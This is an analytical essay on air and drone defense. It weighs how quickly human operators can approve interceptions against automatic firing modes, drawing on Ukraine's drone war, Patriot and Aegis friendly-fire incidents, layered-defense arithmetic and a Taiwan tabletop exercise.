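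Approving a group saves more time when drones arrive together. The software groups tracks that are close together and moving alike. The operator removes anything that doesn't belong and consents once to the rest. A drone that joins later needs a new consent. The earlier calculation assumed that a group of five takes no longer than a single drone, which gave 20 drones in the short window. If the operator instead needs 20 seconds for the group and 4 more to glance at each member, a group of five takes 40 seconds and he clears ten drones. That is still two and a half times as many as he clears one at a time. But one careless consent can send interceptors at a friendly aircraft flying near the group.

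With advance approval, the commander approves a description of targets before the raid starts, for instance anything below 1,000 meters that flies toward the base at 150 to 250 km/h inside a marked zone before 4 a.m. The weapon then fires at whatever fits the description, so approval takes up none of the engagement window. The looser the description, the closer this comes to supervised automatic mode.

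Target descriptions also go out of date. Russia began launching large numbers of jet-powered drones at Ukraine in June 2026. In the week of November 22 to 28, they made up nearly 60 percent of its drones, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*. A speed limit written in the spring for propeller-driven drones could have excluded most of the drones launched that week. Raising the limit would include them, but more friendly aircraft would then fit the description.

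Two operators can divide the sky into sectors so that they don't both work on the same drone. But if they can't cross the boundary, one can sit idle while the other has a queue. In the earlier stream of Shaheds, two operators who each take half the sky are too late for about 6 percent of the drones, compared with 1 to 2 percent when they work from one shared list. An attacker who notices the boundary can make this worse by sending everything through one side. Sectors therefore work best as a default that an idle operator can cross, provided the screen shows which drones the other operator has already taken.

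### What another operator adds

Without that shared screen, operators can duplicate much of each other's work. Suppose eight drones arrive and each of two operators has time to approve four interceptions. If they choose at random, they cover six drones on average. If both start with the nearest drone, they may cover only four, and each of those gets four interceptors when two would be enough. In a raid of 60 drones, random choices would rarely overlap, and the two operators would cover almost eight on average.

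Coordination also takes time. The next table assumes that each approval takes 20 seconds, plus 2 seconds for every other operator who has to be told about it. The 2 seconds is a guess, so the table is meant to show the general pattern as operators are added, not exact rates.

| Operators | Approvals per minute, no coordination | Approvals per minute, with coordination | Approved in 95 seconds, with coordination |
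|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 5.5 | 8 |
| 4 | 12 | 9.2 | 12 |
| 8 | 24 | 14.1 | 16 |

A second operator almost doubles the approval rate, but going from four operators to eight raises it by only about half. Under these assumptions, no number of operators could approve more than 30 interceptions a minute. For a small base, two to four operators is probably the useful range. Beyond that, approving interceptions in groups raises the rate more than adding operators does.

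Some evidence suggests that communication slows operators down. Cummings ran an experiment to measure how much instant messages degraded the performance of Tomahawk controllers. Iversen and DiVita's tactical action officer also communicates with watch stations around the ship, reports to superiors, and answers questions from subordinates. If that officer alone can consent to a shot, adding a sailor gives the officer another message to read but doesn't add an approval. Extra operators raise the approval rate only if they can consent to shots themselves, an authority Col. Wence gave his junior officers in Iraq and Syria.

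Extra operators cost little compared with interceptors. With the eight-hour shifts that the Army adopted after Tower 22, filling one more seat around the clock takes three soldiers, so adding a seat at each of eight bases takes 24. Assuming each soldier costs $150,000 a year, the 24 would cost $3.6 million a year, slightly less than one Patriot interceptor. Covering leave and illness would take somewhat more soldiers.

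Finding and training the extra operators is harder. The Army's Patriot units have been among its most heavily deployed for years, so they have few people to spare. Skill also varies a lot. Three of Wence's soldiers accounted for 28 of the 93 drones his brigade shot down. Better equipment would help too. Iversen and DiVita expect well-designed displays to reduce the training a crew needs, and Cowen and Williams think no amount of training can make up for a confusing display.

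Another obstacle to adding operators is that the services often buy automation to have fewer of them. In 2007, the Predator and Shadow drones each needed a crew of two, and Cummings, Bruni and colleagues described a growing effort to reverse the ratio so that one person could control several drones. *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Crandall and Cummings, 2008) gives lower operating costs as one reason for this effort. Researchers have therefore studied how many machines one person can handle much more than how many decisions a team can make. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues acknowledged that their review left out the larger team to which real operators always belong. The skeptics' proposal to add operators has little experimental support, mostly because few researchers had a reason to test it.

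### Ukraine's parallel crews

Ukraine is the largest test of having many people decide at once. Russia launched at least 57,549 long-range drones at the country between January and October 2026, including 8,100 in May, according to Censor.NET's *How the battle for Ukraine's skies changed in 2026*, which summarizes Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi's (2026) *A war of drones*. The trade journalist Siegel, citing a counter-drone executive's document, reports a peak of 942 launches in 24 hours in March.

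Ukraine stopped 80.2 percent of Russian drones in December 2025 and 90 percent in March, according to *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%* (Kossov, 2026). In the last full week of November, it stopped 83 percent of more than 1,900 drones. These official Ukrainian figures count drones that electronic warfare threw off course as well as those that crews shot down, and the totals include decoys.

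The defenders include aircraft, missile units, jamming units, mobile fire groups with guns, and crews that fly small interceptor drones into the attackers. Delo.ua's *Понад половина перевірених екіпажів дронів-перехоплювачів не збили жодної цілі у 2026 році* gives figures from Pavlo Yelizarov, deputy commander of the Air Force, for more than 300 of the Air Force's interceptor-drone crews. In a year, 170 of the crews had shot down no Shaheds, and only 66 had shot down more than ten. In one region, 24 of 28 crews had shot down nothing. An Air Force spokesman explained that many of the crews were new and still gaining experience. The figures leave out the gun crews and the other services' drone units, so the total number of people making decisions about interceptions is larger but uncertain.

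On the peak day in March, there were about three drones for each of 300 crews, or 14 for each of the 66 crews that had shot down more than ten, which is still manageable over 24 hours. Ukraine needs so many crews because guns and small interceptor drones have limited range and somebody has to be near the drone's path, not because each interception needs approval. At 20 seconds per approval, one person could have approved interceptions of all 942 drones in a little over five hours, if they had arrived evenly.

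Two nights in November suggest what the limit was. Russia launched almost the same number of drones on each.

| Night ending | Drones launched | Stopped | Jet-powered, stopped | Others, stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 18 | 141 | 126 | 59 of 73 | 67 of 68 |
| November 29 | 140 | 101 | 55 of 93 | 46 of 47 |

The figures come from Interfax-Ukraine's *Air defense downs 126 of 141 Russian drones* and UA.News' *On the night of November 29, air defense forces shot down* (2026). The last column is calculated by subtraction. Both sources give morning counts, published while a few drones were still in the air. The crews had nearly the same number of targets to approve on both nights, and missed one of the slower drones each night. Almost all the drones that got through were jet-powered.

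A faster drone leaves less time to decide, so slow approval may have contributed. The more obvious explanation is that many interceptors couldn't catch the jets, and firing an interceptor without approval doesn't help much if it is too slow to reach its target. When Ukraine started its interceptor-drone competition in April 2024, it asked for machines that could engage targets flying at up to 150 km/h, according to Defence24's *Race for the skies*. Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi conclude that the country's leaders had not anticipated jets. Rushton (2026) reported in *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech* that after a night attack on August 20 killed 15 people in Kyiv, drones kept coming through the day and killed two more.

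This kind of defense is well suited to slow drones crossing a wide country. A Shahed that flies 500 km into Ukraine is in the air for more than two and a half hours and may pass several crews, each with its own time to engage. If one crew hesitates, the next can still try. If four crews each have an even chance of stopping a drone, and their failures are independent, about 6 percent of drones get past all four. Ukraine's airspace has also been closed to civilian flights since 2022, so crews seldom have to consider whether a track is an airliner.

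A ship has none of these advantages against missiles. Everyone aboard shares the same radar, launchers and short engagement window, and no crew farther along the route can try again. More operators can help against several subsonic missiles at once, but not against a single supersonic one. Small bases abroad are an intermediate case. Their attackers are slow enough for Ukraine's method, but the Army can't easily post gun crews 100 km out in a country where militias operate.

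### When a fast approval becomes a formality

All these ways of speeding up approval can lead operators to trust the software too much. In one armed-drone experiment that Cummings, Bruni and colleagues reviewed, operators got used to accepting the software's proposals because the proposals were usually right. With more automation, they attacked more things that were not targets. Patriot crews in Iraq similarly overtrusted their system.

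In ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, policy analyst Jacqueline Viteznik proposes requiring at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to kill and the engagement. The number comes mainly from studies of people taking back control from an automated car. Drivers understand almost nothing of the situation in under three seconds, and they gain little from waiting longer than seven.

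A minimum of five seconds per approval would barely slow the crew in the worked example. One operator could give 19 approvals in 95 seconds, more than the four fire channels or the 16 interceptors could use. Viteznik still exempts systems that shoot at incoming munitions, arguing that physics determines how long they have to fire. That makes sense for a rocket seconds from impact, but less so for a Shahed that a 12-mile radar detects six minutes before it arrives.

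A minimum review time is also a poor test by itself, because what the operator can check independently probably matters more than how long the check takes. An operator can look at a screen for five seconds and learn nothing, particularly if it shows only the data the software used to make its recommendation. Another may need only three seconds to remember that a friendly helicopter is due from the north.

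A high rate of correct approvals is also weak evidence that operators prevent mistakes. If one track in 200 is friendly, an operator who approves every interception is right 99.5 percent of the time and never prevents a mistake. The share of friendly tracks that the operator refuses to intercept is more useful, and a commander can measure it by planting friendly tracks in drills. Cowen and Williams recommend simulated critical events for another reason, to keep operators alert through long, quiet shifts.

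The drill should be repeated at different speeds. If operators refuse most of the planted tracks when they have 12 seconds for each but hardly any when they have six, their real approval rate is about five a minute, even if they can press the button ten times a minute.

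## Weapons that already fire automatically and their errors

At five approvals a minute, an operator has 12 seconds for each track. The Phalanx gun, a ship's last defense against missiles, often has less time than that. Under automatic control, it ranks the first six threats it detects at about 9,100 meters and opens fire at about 3,600, according to NavWeaps' *Description for Phalanx*. A subsonic missile flying at 300 meters a second covers the distance between those points in 18 seconds, so if six arrived together, a person would have 3 seconds for each. A missile flying at 1,000 meters a second covers it in 5.5 seconds, less than the 6 seconds that the Naval Postgraduate School engineers allowed for the quickest kind of consent.

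The Phalanx gun holds 1,550 rounds, which last 21 seconds at its full rate of fire, enough for several engagements, according to Defense Industry Daily's *Phalanx CIWS*. When a supersonic missile arrives, the magazine is full and the radar is tracking, so the limit is the time a human takes to approve firing. If a sailor took 8 seconds, the missile would be 1.1 km away before the gun fired.

Even when it fires automatically, the gun can't stop a salvo on its own. It can shoot at only one target at a time, and six subsonic missiles cover the last 3,600 meters in 12 seconds, which leaves 2 seconds for each. The ship's longer-range weapons have to shoot down some of the missiles first.

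### How the automatic settings work

In Phalanx's manual mode, the gun identifies a threat and recommends firing, and an operator fires. In automatic mode, its computer does everything from searching for targets to judging whether they are destroyed. The maker's brochure, General Dynamics OTS's *Phalanx Close-In Weapon System* (2024), calls these functions "completely autonomous". With a sailor at the control panel, this is supervised automatic mode, because the sailor chooses the mode and can break off an engagement with an override. The override is of very little use against a supersonic missile.

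C-RAM, the land version, shoots at rockets and similar threats. A rocket fired from 5 km away that averages 300 meters a second lands in about 17 seconds, so the time pressure is similar to a ship's. But friendly helicopters and drones fly low over a base, and the gun's falling shells are a bigger problem there than at sea. A base commander therefore has more reason than a ship's captain to want a person's approval before the gun fires.

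Aegis, the combat system on the Navy's cruisers and destroyers, has more settings. Operators control its computers with "doctrine statements", which define automatic actions for targets that meet set conditions, according to the Navy training text *Fire Control Systems*. A statement whose action is to fire works like the advance approval described earlier. FAS's *Weapon Posture 1*, a slide from a Navy surface warfare course, leaves automatic engagement to "command discretion" and recommends that posture for exercises or when operational commanders order it. Under FAS's *Battle Orders*, from the same course, captains are to set out how much latitude their tactical action officer has to release weapons. NAVSEA, the Navy command responsible for its ships, describes an ordinary engagement in which operators still select the weapon while the computer works out when to fire and where to intercept.

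The Army's Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which it won't fire unless a person authorizes the shot, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless a person stops it. The crew can also abort the missile in flight. In lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004), a tactical control officer identifies the target and decides whether to engage it, and an assistant fires the missile.

In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, describes the history of its automatic mode. Engineers adapted the firing logic from Safeguard, a system designed to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where a mistaken shot was a small worry. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode because the software handled unusual or ambiguous situations badly. The Army later upgraded Patriot to stop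 ballistic missiles, and in the 1991 Gulf War crews switched to automatic against Iraqi Scuds. Hawley is generally wary of automation, but he accepts the reason for the switch, which is that ballistic missile engagements are too complex and too short for a person to take part in each step.

So Patriot also counts against the skeptical case, and it protects a far larger area than a ship's gun does.

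### Hypersonic missiles and close-range swarms

Supporters of automatic firing now cite two newer threats. One is hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can maneuver on the way. Binsanqoor, who works for the Emirati defense company EDGE, writes in *Rebalancing Hypersonic Advantage* (2025) that a hypersonic missile launched from 500 km away may arrive in five minutes or less.

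The crew's share of those five minutes depends on when its radar detects the missile. Suppose an interceptor has to meet the missile at least 20 km out and takes 60 seconds to get there. At 1.7 km a second, the crew must launch while the missile is still 122 km away. If the radar detects the missile at 200 km, the crew has 46 seconds to decide. If it detects the missile at 120 km, even an automatic weapon would fire too late. Each second of approval requires another 1.7 km of detection range, so an operator who takes 20 seconds per approval needs 156 km of range for a single missile and 258 km for four that arrive together.

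In 2026 Lt. Gen. Rick Zellman, deputy commander of U.S. Space Command, said that this kind of threat would require looking at "more than man-in-the-loop", and he named outer-layer weapons such as THAAD, Patriot and the SM-3. TWZ's *U.S. Must Fuse Missile Warning And Defense To Defeat Future Threats*, which reported the speech, explains "man on the loop" as heavy automation in which a person still approves critical decisions, so it would keep human approval and add better software. Zellman also wants satellites that track missiles through their flight, which would give crews more time. Binsanqoor describes the time pressure in dramatic terms but wants people to keep the final authority while software ranks targets and recommends shots. He gives no timings for those people, so his paper doesn't show that they would be fast enough.

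A swarm released close to its target is a harder problem for the skeptics. Suppose 40 small drones take off from trucks 1.5 km from an airfield and fly in at 30 meters a second. If the keep-out distance is 200 meters and a shot takes 5 seconds to arrive, the crew has about 38 seconds before it must fire its last shot. The table compares this with the other examples, and its last two columns show how many approvals one operator could give.

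| Attacker | Time to decide | Approvals at 20 seconds each | Approvals at 6 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supersonic missile, Phalanx gun | 5.5 s | 0 | 0 |
| Subsonic missile, Phalanx gun | 18 s | 0 | 3 |
| 40 small drones released 1.5 km away | 38 s | 1 | 6 |
| Hypersonic missile detected at 200 km | 46 s | 2 | 7 |
| Shahed, 4-mile radar | 95 s | 4 | 15 |
| Shahed, 12-mile radar | 345 s | 17 | 57 |

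A gun that needs 3 seconds per drone could stop about 12 of the 40 in those 38 seconds. If software had already lined up the shots, two operators taking 6 seconds per consent could just about keep up with one such gun, but not with three. One consent for the whole group would release all three guns, but taking 20 seconds to give it would use up about half of their firing time.

The attack would probably also be a surprise. The crew at Tower 22 had four minutes and didn't notice the drone on its screen, so a crew with 38 seconds might need most of that time to realize what was happening. A weapon in supervised automatic mode could be firing by then.

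### How far the precedent reaches

Skeptics reply that the Phalanx is the innermost layer of a defense and covers a small area. A gun that opens fire at 3,600 meters covers about 41 square kilometers, whereas an interceptor with a 100 km range covers about 31,000. A captain can keep friendly aircraft out of the smaller area, and an object closing at missile speed inside it is very unlikely to be friendly, but neither is true of the outer layers.

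The rule seems right for the gun, but it doesn't fit Patriot. A better test is whether there is too little time for a human to approve the interception and nothing friendly resembles the target. A falling ballistic missile should meet both conditions, since it comes down steeply and faster than any airplane.

The precedent of automatic weapons such as the Phalanx mostly doesn't apply to Shaheds. A Shahed flies no faster than a light airplane or a friendly drone might, and a crew usually has a minute or more to respond. The precedent fits best in the drone's last kilometer, which takes under 20 seconds. It therefore supports an automatic short-range gun at a base when no friendly aircraft are nearby, but does little to support automatic firing of interceptors that reach out 10 km. Defense One cites the Phalanx as a precedent for Gainey's proposal, but acknowledges that a ship in open water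 is much less likely to hit something it shouldn't.

The Marine Corps has begun training with a vehicle-mounted defense called MADIS, which combines radar, cameras, jammers, Stinger missiles and a 30 mm gun. According to Defense One, it tracks threats much faster than a person can, and in March 2025 Anduril won a $200 million contract to give it more autonomy and a small interceptor drone. These facts don't show whether a Marine approves each shot, so neither side can yet cite MADIS as a precedent.

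### Patriot in 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were protecting. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted eight successes and one probable success. Patriot batteries also shot down two allied aircraft, a British Tornado and a U.S. Navy F-18, killing three aircrew. Friendly aircraft accounted for two of the 11 engagements, or 18 percent, a rate the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable.

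The Board found several causes. The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises. Data links were so weak that a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The Board thought heavy missile attacks would require this automation, but Iraq involved about 41,000 friendly flights and nine missile engagements.

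Very accurate software can still hit nearly as many friends as enemies if almost everything in the air is friendly. The Board reckoned that the 60 or so Patriot units had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. If there were two million, software that misjudged one in a million would have produced two shootdowns.

The second shootdown happened after commanders had tried to put a person back in control. After the software mistook the Tornado for a missile that homes in on radars, units left Patriot in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. Radar interference later produced a false ballistic missile track, and a tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that the director only wanted to prepare, but the batteries below him were still in automatic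 mode, so he had in effect unknowingly approved a shot. The first available launcher fired and destroyed the F-18.

An Army board of inquiry recommended a reprimand because he hadn't ended the engagement after the launch. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The Cipher Brief essay argues more generally that if operators can't verify what a system proposes, more of the responsibility falls on the people who built it, tested it and set its limits.

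Hawley is not a neutral witness, because he warned the Army against the automatic mode in 1992 and says the accidents didn't surprise him. But the Board independently asked for "more operator involvement and control". According to SpaceNews, Raytheon, which makes Patriot, said the Board's report confirmed that the system had performed as designed. That may well be true, since Patriot was designed for a different kind of war.

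Putting people back in control required better crews as well as a different switch setting. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory recommended giving operators more effective control and reexamining how much expertise Patriot crews need, according to *Not by widgets alone* in Armed Forces Journal. Another of the laboratory's reports found that crews training on new Patriot software in 2005 and 2006 completed the scheduled events but missed their performance objectives. The Army's air defense commander described the job to the laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic," which also makes it hard to practice for.

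### Errors that people approved

The deadliest known error involving these weapons was a human decision. On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The captain believed he was firing at an attacking Iranian fighter. The Navy's investigation found that the ship's Aegis system had recorded the airliner climbing while crew members reported it descending.

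On December 22, 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired on two Navy jets that were returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman. Its crew mistook the first, an F/A-18 that had been refueling other jets, for a Houthi cruise missile. The two aviators ejected before the ship's missile hit, and rescuers recovered them. A second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind another F/A-18. The crew also targeted a third jet but didn't fire, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos*.

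The Navy published its investigation a year later, and TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes the findings. The ship's friend-or-foe identification was failing, and the sailors on watch didn't know it. Its data link with other units was degraded. Its radar coverage had been low while a helicopter landed, and the radar plane overhead had trouble too. The crew ignored or didn't hear calls to cease fire. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group and hadn't helped plan that night's mission. Investigators called the captain's decision to fire "neither responsible nor prudent".

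Requiring the captain's consent didn't protect the jets, partly because the captain was looking at the same bad data that an automatic weapon would have used. With the identification system down, automatic firing might have hit them as well. But the captain had other sources, including the carrier and the schedule of returning flights, and better training could have taught the crew to use them. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, some of them on many other ships, and started 15 training initiatives.

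In March 2026, Kuwaiti forces shot down three U.S. F-15Es over Kuwait during an Iranian attack. All six aviators ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses", which suggests a ground battery. However, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, citing people familiar with the matter, pointed to a Kuwaiti fighter. Air Force Times' *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (2026) also attributes all three losses to a Kuwaiti fighter. If that is correct, a pilot fired, and the case belongs with the human errors. Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026) noted that, as of September, the public still had no full explanation of how the misidentification happened.

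I wouldn't put much weight on the difference between Patriot's error rate and the Navy's in the Red Sea campaign. The Navy fired about 240 interceptors. At two per target, that is roughly 120 engagements, and the two against friendly jets would be 1.7 percent. Patriot's rate is 18 percent, but that is two errors in 11 engagements, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2 to 52 percent. The Patriot crews also had far fewer enemy weapons to shoot at, which pushes their rate up, and it isn't clear that a person approved every shot in the Red Sea.

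All of these cases involved failed identification. In at least two of them, the shootdowns by Patriot and the Gettysburg, the electronic friend-or-foe system was already unreliable. A defense with that problem will shoot at friendly aircraft with or without human approval. Automatic firing makes the error harder to stop, and approval helps only if the person knows something the software doesn't.

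### Interceptors spent on false tracks and decoys

An automatic weapon may also waste interceptors on things that a person would have ignored. There is little public data on this. One of Patriot's 11 engagements in 2003 began with a false track, but 11 engagements are too few to generalize from. Published interception counts, such as Ukraine's, include decoys but don't compare automatic shots with those a person approved.

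In the earlier comparison of firing plans, stopping 100 drones took 200 interceptors when firing in pairs and 120 with shoot-look-shoot. Suppose a crew rejects every false track but approves so slowly that it has to fire in pairs, while an automatic weapon has time for shoot-look-shoot. The automatic weapon fires two interceptors at each false track, because there is nothing there to hit. It still uses fewer interceptors overall if there are fewer than roughly 40 false tracks for every 100 drones. An interceptor can destroy a decoy, so each decoy uses up only 1.2 interceptors on average, and the break-even point is about 67 decoys for every 100 drones.

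The older radars at the American bases in Iraq and Syria showed so many false tracks that an automatic weapon there could have fired 48 interceptors at two dozen of them before the first real drone appeared. In a large raid with good radar, automatic firing could work better than requiring human approval. But if the radar's range also gives the crew time to fire, check the result and fire again if needed (shoot-look-shoot), every interceptor that the automatic weapon fires at a false track is a net loss.

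What a mistaken firing wastes also depends on the weapon. A 2-second burst from a Phalanx uses about 150 rounds, a tenth of its magazine, and its makers have changed its software to match the length of each burst to the type of target. A Patriot missile fired at a false track is much harder to replace than those rounds.

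## Layered and passive defense

Most air defenses are layered, meaning that several weapons of different range each engage what the one before it missed. On a ship, for example, longer-range missiles thin out a salvo before it reaches the Phalanx gun.

### Where layers put the decisions

If each of three layers stops 70 percent of the attackers that reach it, 30 out of 100 attackers get past the first layer, 9 get past the second, and about 3 get past the third.

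Layered defense requires more approvals in total, but it helps because it moves most of them outward, where there is more time. With one approval per attacker at each layer, the crews give 139 approvals (100 + 30 + 9), where a single layer would need 100. Suppose fighters have 100 km of desert in which to engage Shaheds. The drones take about 32 minutes to cross it, long enough for one person to approve 97 interceptions at 20 seconds each. The innermost crew, behind a 4-mile radar, has only 95 seconds, but it faces nine drones instead of 100. Two operators could approve eight of those interceptions. With a 12-mile radar, one operator could approve all nine.

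Layers save interceptors for the same reason that shoot-look-shoot does. If interceptors hit 70 percent of the time, a single layer with no time to check results would have to fire 300 of them at 100 attackers, three at each, to let only about three through. Three layers that each fire one interceptor at every remaining attacker would use about 139 for the same result.

Layered defenses can also work with less accurate interceptors. A table in 38 North's *Layered Defenses and Interceptor Efficiency* shows how often interceptors must hit to give a defense a 75 percent chance of stopping all 50 warheads in an attack, with each layer assigning two interceptors to each warhead. The required hit rate is 92 percent with one layer and 73 percent with two. If the second layer fires only at warheads that survived the first, it uses about eight interceptors in addition to the first layer's 100.

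Strikes on launchers add a layer of defense ahead of the others. Pettyjohn and Campbell report that a month of heavier American strikes on Yemen in 2025 cut Houthi ballistic missile launches by 69 percent and drone attacks by 55 percent. A 55 percent cut would reduce the raid of 100 to 45, and the three layers would then let about one through. Isler (2026), in *The New Era of Air and Missile Defense*, describes the same effect in that year's war with Iran, where defenders could shift to cheaper munitions once American and Israeli strikes had reduced the launches. These strikes also need human decisions, and mistakes can be worse than in interception. FPRI's interviewees said the drones' launchers were easy to disguise as civilian trucks and often were civilian trucks.

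### When layers fail together

The layer arithmetic assumes independence, meaning that an attacker that gets past one layer has the same chance as any other attacker of getting past the next. Kaminer and Ben-Asher (2010) argue in *A methodology for estimating and optimizing effectiveness of Non-Independent Layered Defense* that this assumption is false, although almost all the published literature makes it.

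A shared radar is the simplest way for layers to lose their independence. *A simple model for calculating ballistic missile defense effectiveness* (Wilkening, 2000) separates the chance of detecting, tracking and classifying a warhead from the chance that an interceptor hits it. Suppose one radar serves all three layers and misses five of 100 drones. The layers stop about 92 of the other 95, so seven or eight drones get through in total, compared with about three if the radar had detected them all. A fourth layer using the same radar would stop about two more, but adding layers that depend on that radar would never stop the five it missed.

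An attacker can also destroy the radar. Isler, a retired Air Force brigadier general, writes that fixed sensors proved vulnerable in the 2026 war, and he cites a Washington Post investigation of satellite images that found damage at 15 American military sites, including air defense equipment. He proposes a network in which any sensor can guide any weapon. At present, he says, each interceptor depends on its own sensor, which has to build its own track before the crew can fire, so every layer repeats that delay. Isler now works for Northrop Grumman, the main contractor for the Army program closest to this idea, and he discloses the conflict of interest. The network would make the loss of one radar less serious, but all the layers would run on the same software and data links, so a fault there could affect all of them.

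The interceptors can also share a fault. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Comments on the Ground-Based Midcourse Missile Defense Test Record* describes a test of the American defense against long-range missiles that reportedly failed because of a battery problem apparently common to both types of interceptor. Earlier, easier tests hadn't revealed the problem.

Layers can also interfere with each other. The Coyote launcher at al-Tanf wouldn't work with a friendly transponder nearby, so a fighter that chased a drone toward the base could have disabled the base's own defense. On the night of Iran's April 2024 attack on Israel, debris from intercepted ballistic missiles fell through the corridors fighters were using to return to base, and some pilots had to maneuver hard to avoid it. Debris also fell while ground crews were out refueling and rearming the jets.

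A mixed attack breaks the assumption even when nothing malfunctions. Suppose half of the 100 drones have propellers and half have jet engines, and each layer stops 95 percent of the propeller drones and 45 percent of the jets. The outer layer still stops 70 of the 100. But 27 or 28 of the remaining 30 are jets, so the second layer stops only about half of those 30, and eight drones get past the third. These rates are fairly close to Ukraine's in the raid of November 29.

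A commander who measured only the outer layer would expect three leakers and get eight. The inner crew would face 15 fast drones instead of nine of average speed, so it would have more interceptions to approve and less time for each.

### A planning game about Taiwan

In 2025 Pettyjohn and Campbell published the results of a tabletop exercise that tested layered defenses against Chinese drones. They set it on day 42 of a war over Taiwan and assumed that the United States and China had depleted their advanced long-range missiles and long-range interceptors. Three teams, playing American military planners, positioned their forces and drew up air defense plans. Their near-future equipment included limited numbers of lasers, microwave weapons, jammers, interceptor drones, and cannons with improved ammunition.

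Each team had two problems. In one, a Marine regiment defended positions on Yonaguni, a Japanese island near Taiwan. In the other, Army air defenders protected fighters spread over several bases on Mindanao, in the Philippines. The organizers had scripted six attacks.

| Place | Attack | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| Yonaguni | 3 salvos of 6 propeller drones, 2 minutes apart | fuel, supplies, hidden launchers |
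| Yonaguni | an unmanned boat carrying two kinds of small attack drones | radars, launchers, troops |
| Yonaguni | an autonomous swarm of about 220 small drones | radars, launchers |
| Mindanao | 4 salvos of 5 jet drones, 1 minute apart | fuel or runways |
| Mindanao | 35 jet drones, 4 cruise missiles and 1 ballistic missile | F-35 fighters, fuel |
| Mindanao | 30 autonomous jet drones at once | F-35 fighters |

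In the swarm, 200 fast drones carried three-pound bombs, and five larger drones carried four small bombs each. It was "self-healing", which usually means that the remaining drones reorganize when some go down.

The distance between positions strongly affected how well they could be defended. Yonaguni covers less than 11 square miles, so the Marines' scattered positions could protect one another, and the teams had ample defenses against the first two attacks. Spreading aircraft out protects them from a single strike but adds places to defend. On Mindanao, the bases were about 100 miles apart. Most anti-drone weapons have a short range, so each base needed its own full set of defensive layers, and there weren't enough for every base.

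The supply of interceptors was the next problem. Pettyjohn and Campbell think China has enough drones to launch hundreds of waves like these, while the United States would have to carry new interceptors hundreds of miles to each base under attack.

They also concluded that any defense that stops drones one at a time eventually fails, either because it runs out of interceptors or because it can't re-aim quickly enough. This is the fire-channel limit from the worked raid. If the small drones fly at 40 meters a second toward guns that reach 2 km, and the keep-out distance is 200 meters, each gun has 45 seconds to fire. That is enough for 15 drones at 3 seconds each, so stopping 220 would take 15 guns that never miss. A person approving fire on each drone separately, at 6 seconds apiece, would need 22 minutes. Approving fire on the whole swarm at once would remove that delay, but the defenders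 would still need the 15 guns.

In the simpler attacks, approval could well have mattered. Six propeller drones every two minutes is three a minute, which is as many interceptions as one operator can approve at 20 seconds each. Five jets a minute is too many for one operator but manageable for two.

Pettyjohn and Campbell agree only partly with the skeptics. They expect some drones to get through every active defense, and they want shelters and other passive measures at fixed sites. But they also call for an automated command system that uses artificial intelligence to assign weapons to targets and coordinate the different launchers. In a mixed attack, they point out, drones, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles arrive at different speeds from different directions, so protecting one area exposes another. Such a system could still require human approval before firing.

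The exercise is good evidence about some of these questions and almost none about others. Planners who place real launchers on a real map soon find that the bases are too far apart, and this doesn't depend much on who plays the enemy. But the Chinese side followed a script, so it couldn't exploit weaknesses in the teams' plans, and an actual opponent would probably have done better. The organizers had to estimate the ranges of imaginary Chinese drones. They also built the shortage of long-range interceptors into the scenario, so it isn't a finding of the exercise.

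Most important for this debate, the players wrote plans instead of approving shots at consoles against a clock. The exercise therefore can't show how many interceptions a crew would have approved in time or whether automatic firing would have stopped more drones. Three teams are also too few to estimate how often a plan would work.

### Lasers and microwaves

Some newer weapons are less constrained by the limits that skeptics emphasize. The table compares them with missiles and guns. The last column is an inference from how each weapon works.

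| Weapon | Ammunition | Targets at once | Reach | Limit it probably reaches first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interceptor missiles | few and expensive | one per missile | longest | magazine |
| Guns | plentiful and cheap | one per gun | short | re-aiming |
| High-energy laser | none needed, only power | one | short | time spent on each target |
| High-power microwave | none needed, only power | many small drones | a few kilometers | reach |

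A laser has to keep its beam on one spot until the drone fails, then turn to the next drone. Suppose it takes 5 seconds to disable each drone and 2 seconds to re-aim, and the laser can damage a Shahed from 3 km away. With a keep-out distance of 1 km, the drones are in range for 39 seconds, long enough for the laser to stop five. An operator behind a 12-mile radar could approve 15 interceptions before the first drone came within range, so removing approval would not let the laser stop more drones. Dust, humidity and bad weather weaken the beam, and the power and cooling equipment makes the weapon hard to move. A less powerful laser can dazzle a drone's camera, but a Shahed following a programmed route may not need a camera.

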